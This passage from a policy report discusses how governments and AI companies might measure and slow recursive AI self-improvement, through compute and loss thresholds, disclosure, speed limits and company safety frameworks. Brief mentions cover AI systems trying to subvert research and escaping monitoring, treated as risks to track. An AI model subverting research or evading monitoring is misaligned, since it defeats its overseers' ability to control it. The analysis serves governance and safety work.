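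Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. If they are, California's law would apply to Anthropic as a company, but the law's duties for particular models would still not cover many capable ones. Because Anthropic gave an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, nobody can use the statement to calculate how fast its algorithms have improved.

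Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples every year, but only one year if efficiency grows tenfold annually. A threshold meant to track a constant level of capability would have to keep falling, and regulators would need the companies' data to know how quickly.

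Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce, particularly across borders. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a three-month training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips, while one of 10^25 needs about 3,200. backslashN worries that international agreements that monitor large computing clusters could fail if smaller, unmonitored clusters could train dangerous models.

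Thresholds for single models can also miss the experiments in the research loop. A company could test 1,000 ideas in runs of 10^24 operations each, using 10^27 operations in total, without any run coming near either threshold. Those experiments might produce most of the company's algorithmic progress for the year. A rule based on a company's total research compute would cover them.

### Loss and other replacements for compute

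In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety limits, and published OpenAI's record. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms and data improve, even if the training run is no larger. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main problem with loss as a measure is that it doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Radar Digital also reports the reverse problem at OpenAI. METR estimates that the company's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, yet growth in measured capability hasn't sped up nearly as much. Researchers don't agree on why.

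Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Kaplan warns that if regulators limited only pretraining, companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which could introduce its own safety problems.

Anthropic instead proposes measuring the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the company's internal processes would take part. This is a better basis for judging risk than compute or loss alone. But to estimate r, regulators would also need to know how much research effort went in.

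### The costs of disclosure

A rival that learns how much compute a model took also learns how efficient the developer's methods are and whether a cheaper way to train it exists. A detailed spending split could reveal which research directions a company is prioritizing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that OpenAI's loss data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought, however, that shared safety measures were more urgent. McCandlish said much the same about Anthropic's disclosure.

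Companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends this for four metrics: how companies distribute their compute, what share of their research spending goes to compute, how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. It suggests that governments might collect the data as industry-wide totals.

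Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide the differences that matter most. If one company's pace of progress had doubled and another's hadn't changed, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in autumn 2026, the average would describe neither. Totals also protect secrets less well in a small industry. If only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

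Companies might also game the measures, most easily by relabelling their work, such as by describing a research experiment as product testing. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would be hard to game. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they ignore activities that use very little compute.

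That definition is meant for limiting compute, where overcounting is the safer mistake. For estimating r, which depends only on growth rates, consistency matters more. If a company overcounts its research compute by 20% one year and 60% the next, the estimate of r comes out too low. A company that wanted to appear further from an acceleration could therefore gradually widen its definition of research.

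Outside evaluators could catch such changes if they saw the underlying records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to require evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. The evaluators would be much more useful to a regulator if they could pass on the figures that companies now redact from public reports.

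## Which rules for self-improving AI make sense under each answer?

The right rules for AI systems that help build their successors depend on what limits the pace of research. A freeze on new chips, for example, would gradually slow progress in some of the models above but do nothing to stop an acceleration in others. Nobody knows which model is right, so governments need rules that would work reasonably well under several of them.

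### When progress follows inputs

If r is below 1, the pace of fully automated research eventually follows the growth rate of its compute. A government that halved that growth rate would eventually halve the rate of progress, and could adjust the limit as it learned more.

Suppose a government froze the stock of chips when efficiency was doubling every 4.5 months. With an r of 0.8 and a lambda of 1, software progress would take about two years to slow to half its original pace.

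Even with diminishing returns, the pace of AI progress could jump at first when AI takes over the research. A government that expects diminishing returns can revise most of its rules as evidence arrives, but it still needs a plan for that jump.

### When research needs more chips

If returns are high but AI researchers depend on experiments, whoever controls the compute sets the pace of AI development, so a rule's effect depends on which compute it covers. This table shows how much research effort falls when a government halves the compute of a laboratory that has 1,000 times its present labour. It uses the earlier production function, with equal weights for labour and experimental compute.

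| Sigma | Only experimental compute halved | All research compute halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.83 | 43% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |

A limit on experiments works well if sigma is low, but it has almost no effect if AI labour can easily replace experiments. A limit on all research compute halves effort in every row, because it also covers the inference compute that runs AI researchers. That makes it the better choice for a government that doesn't know sigma, but it is harder to enforce, since a company can run the same model on the same chips for research and for customers.

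### When more chips aren't needed

In the example by Chan and colleagues, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, even with a fixed stock of chips. If that example is right, freezing the stock of chips would not prevent the acceleration, but halving a company's research compute would delay it. With a lambda of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take 46 months instead of 23.

Timing is the bigger difficulty. In the 17-month example, the pace takes more than nine months to double, but less than eight more to reach ten times its starting level. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. If a legislature passed a law with the same delay on the day the pace doubled, the pace in the equation would reach infinity before the law took effect. With a lambda of 0.5, the pace would take nearly 20 months to go from twice to ten times its starting level, and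 the law would take effect before it got there.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They propose that policymakers consider:

- making further development or deployment conditional on safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research, or on wider consultation
- limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period
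- working with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research workloads
- requiring companies to run some automated research systems on isolated networks
- preparing tools to verify that companies and countries are keeping to any agreement on pace.

A speed limit could be useful even if society could eventually adapt to the same capabilities, because risks and defences don't always speed up together. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In cybersecurity, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI, so a speed limit might help less.

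Their paper also warns that governments could abuse these powers. A badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down research at every company except its favourite. Delay also has downsides, since faster AI progress might bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They ask policymakers to weigh both problems against the risks of an unchecked explosion, but they don't say which are greater.

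### When each generation takes time

If the time between model generations determines how fast AI improves, a required minimum interval between models directly limits the feedback loop. In Solomonoff's example, where computers eventually doubled in speed every three months, a six-month minimum would halve their final growth rate.

But a minimum interval between models doesn't limit how much each one improves on the last. In the earlier example with three-month generations and growing gains, A still rose 1.6 million-fold in a year. A limit on the gain per model isn't enough by itself either, because a company could introduce a slightly better model every day. Together, the two rules limit yearly growth. If each model can be at most twice as efficient as its predecessor and generations have to be at least three months apart, efficiency can't rise more than 16-fold in a year.

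Ord lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly speed limits on capability, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches. He doesn't evaluate them, but warns that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Requiring a minimum time between models without limiting the gains from each could make this worse, since companies might save up their improvements for one large jump.

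Because companies can't fully test a model before they train it, a speed limit would have to restrict how they use finished models, including for their own research. It would also have to cover better scaffolding and further training, or companies could keep improving an old model while they waited to introduce a new one.

### Slowing the loop or weakening it

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates measures that slow the feedback from measures that make it weaker. The model asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability produces a larger or a smaller gain in the next round. This depends on

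R_AI = (gain in research productivity × share of that gain that reaches the next model) / rate at which research gets harder

Improvements compound if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived from elasticities.

In the basic version of the model, adding chips, money or researchers speeds up progress without changing R_AI, so limiting them slows progress but doesn't stop improvements from compounding. Human review can lower R_AI by reducing the share of AI-made improvements that reach the next model. If R_AI is 1.2 and stricter review cuts that share from 60% to 45%, R_AI falls to 0.9 and improvements stop compounding.

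Longer generations can slow how fast improvements compound, though they don't change R_AI. When research is very fast, improvements compound at a rate of about ln(R_AI) divided by the generation time, so doubling the generation time halves the rate. The generation time hardly matters when research is slow, so a required interval between generations would have little effect early on and a much larger one after research had sped up.

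The separation is less clean in practice because, as Burtsev notes, compute can also strengthen the loop, for instance by shortening development cycles. Nobody has measured the terms in R_AI, and the paper's scenarios use illustrative values. The paper's most useful lesson for policy is that a rule can slow AI development considerably without removing the tendency to accelerate, which would remain if the government lifted the rule.

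### What the companies' own thresholds do

The leading developers have written their own rules for automated AI research. These are the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Company | Speed threshold | Automation threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review |
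| OpenAI | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist | Safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | Tighter security and a safety review before large internal deployments |

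In each row, meeting either threshold triggers a response, although Google DeepMind asks for stronger security at the automation threshold than at the speed threshold.

All three companies refer to speed, but a developer that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's. Anthropic's definition concerns the pace of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean growing it 81-fold in a year. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would have been a much lower bar.

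A speed threshold also needs to specify a cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. A rule triggered only by a doubling in the speed of progress would almost have applied then, even though AI was doing little of the research. Anthropic's condition about the cause avoids this problem.

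Even a speed threshold with a cause attached might be crossed too late or for the wrong reason. In Burtsev's model, improvements can start to compound before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be very fast without any compounding. An estimate of how much each new AI model adds to research would be a better early warning.

None of these thresholds automatically limits the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits at this point to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and says it can't guarantee on its own that such advanced AI will be safe. OpenAI's requirement sounds stricter, because the company would have to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework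 never defines what counts as adequate. It adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

OpenAI has since started rewriting its framework. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20% (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If the stock of chips doubles every seven months, a company makes up for that overhead in less than two months, so such monitoring need not slow research much.

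In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards work, starting with people's ability to monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it. A rule like this could control the pace of development under any value of r, because developers would have to wait for proven safeguards however fast research became, but its effectiveness would depend entirely on the quality of the monitoring test.

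### What economists' models recommend

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a productive technology that might be dangerous. In the model, society learns about the danger over time, and some of the damage is irreversible. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth makes it best to adopt even more slowly.

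This is a good argument for caution about using AI in power grids or hospitals, but it applies less directly to AI research, because a company can use its models to build better ones without waiting for other industries to adopt them. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the company's income and so weaken the economic feedback loop, but it would leave the software loop mostly intact.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) weighs growth against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

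In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because they would then be risking their lives for longer lives as well as more consumption.

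Jones's model assumes that risk accumulates each year, which matters a lot for an intelligence explosion. If growth doubled to 20% while the annual risk stayed at 1%, it would be worth going further with AI. If the risk came from each step of progress instead, doubling the pace would also double the annual risk. Society should then stop at the same level of technology, with the same total risk, but it would get there in half the time. If faster progress also left less time to make each step safe, society should stop at a lower level.

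So neither paper shows how fast AI research should go. A speed limit makes sense mainly if going slower reduces the risk of each step, which is plausible if people use the extra time for safety work.

### A lead that grows by itself

Increasing returns could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose two companies follow the path in the 17-month example, one four months behind the other. Four months is about how far the best openly available models lag behind the best closed ones, by one estimate that Chan and colleagues cite.

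When the second company starts, the leader's algorithms are about 1.8 times as efficient as its own. The gap grows to 2.5-fold by the time the leader's pace has doubled, and to 18-fold by the time it has risen tenfold. With steady growth, the gap would stay at about 1.8-fold, and with an r of 0.8 and a lambda of 1, it would shrink to about 1.4-fold after two years. These figures assume that the second company learns nothing from the first, which is unlikely while staff change jobs and researchers publish.

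If returns diminish, competition authorities can wait for rivals to catch up and intervene if they don't. If returns increase, waiting could make a lead much harder to reverse. Authorities could make the leader share its methods, but that could also speed up the whole industry. In Burtsev's model, suppose each of two companies has an R_AI of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from its rival's. A regulator who examined each company separately would see that neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but would miss that together they have an R_AI of 1.1 and could.

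Competition law can also hinder a slowdown. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict their output, so companies that wanted to pause together might need an exemption. Rules can protect incumbents, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier safety duties should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and not to start-ups. OpenAI, where Lehane is head of global affairs, would be covered.

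A country that pauses alone loses the most ground under increasing returns, which is also when the case for slowing down is strongest. A four-month pause early on might give up a modest lead, but the same pause later could leave the country far behind. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to meet its full safety standards regardless of what its rivals did. It worried that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

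Chan and colleagues add that a country might threaten or take pre-emptive action if it expected a rival to gain a decisive military advantage. They recommend verifiable agreements, incident sharing, and war games to prepare for a crisis. Verification matters more if returns to scale are increasing, because a country could gain much more from a few months of cheating.

### The case for waiting

People who oppose early rules can accept that AI may be harmful and still point out that nobody has reliably measured r, that the best available calibration found no self-sustaining acceleration, and that Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up as recently as October 2026. A strict limit now would delay medical and economic benefits to prevent something that might never happen.

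Early rules could also target the wrong thing, as California's compute threshold did when most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. A detailed speed limit written in 2023 would probably have focused on pretraining and missed reasoning models. Bad rules can be hard to repeal, particularly once large companies benefit from them. A government that can decide which AI research may continue also has a dangerous amount of power, whatever the law was meant to do.

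A pause might even make the later acceleration sharper. If research stopped for a year while the stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, companies would restart with 3.3 times as many chips. With a lambda of 0.5, fully automated research would then start at about 1.8 times the speed it would have had without the pause. Researchers would also have spent that year without more advanced models, which they may need in order to learn how to make such models safe. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met, so some of the slowdown a pause is meant to produce may happen without one.

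These are strong arguments against tight limits that apply immediately. They are weaker against rules that take effect only after several measurements show an acceleration, because such rules impose little burden if the acceleration never comes. Governments could reduce the danger of abuse by giving the rules an expiry date and letting courts review any decision to use them, though courts would have to work unusually fast.

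A dormant rule needs a reliable trigger. If uncertainty about a company's pace is as wide as METR's about Anthropic, a rule that took effect at twice the old pace could halt a company that had barely sped up, or fail to restrain one that had tripled its pace. A graduated rule would be safer. Early signs of acceleration could trigger closer inspection and a test of the procedures for pausing research, while limits on the pace would require stronger evidence.
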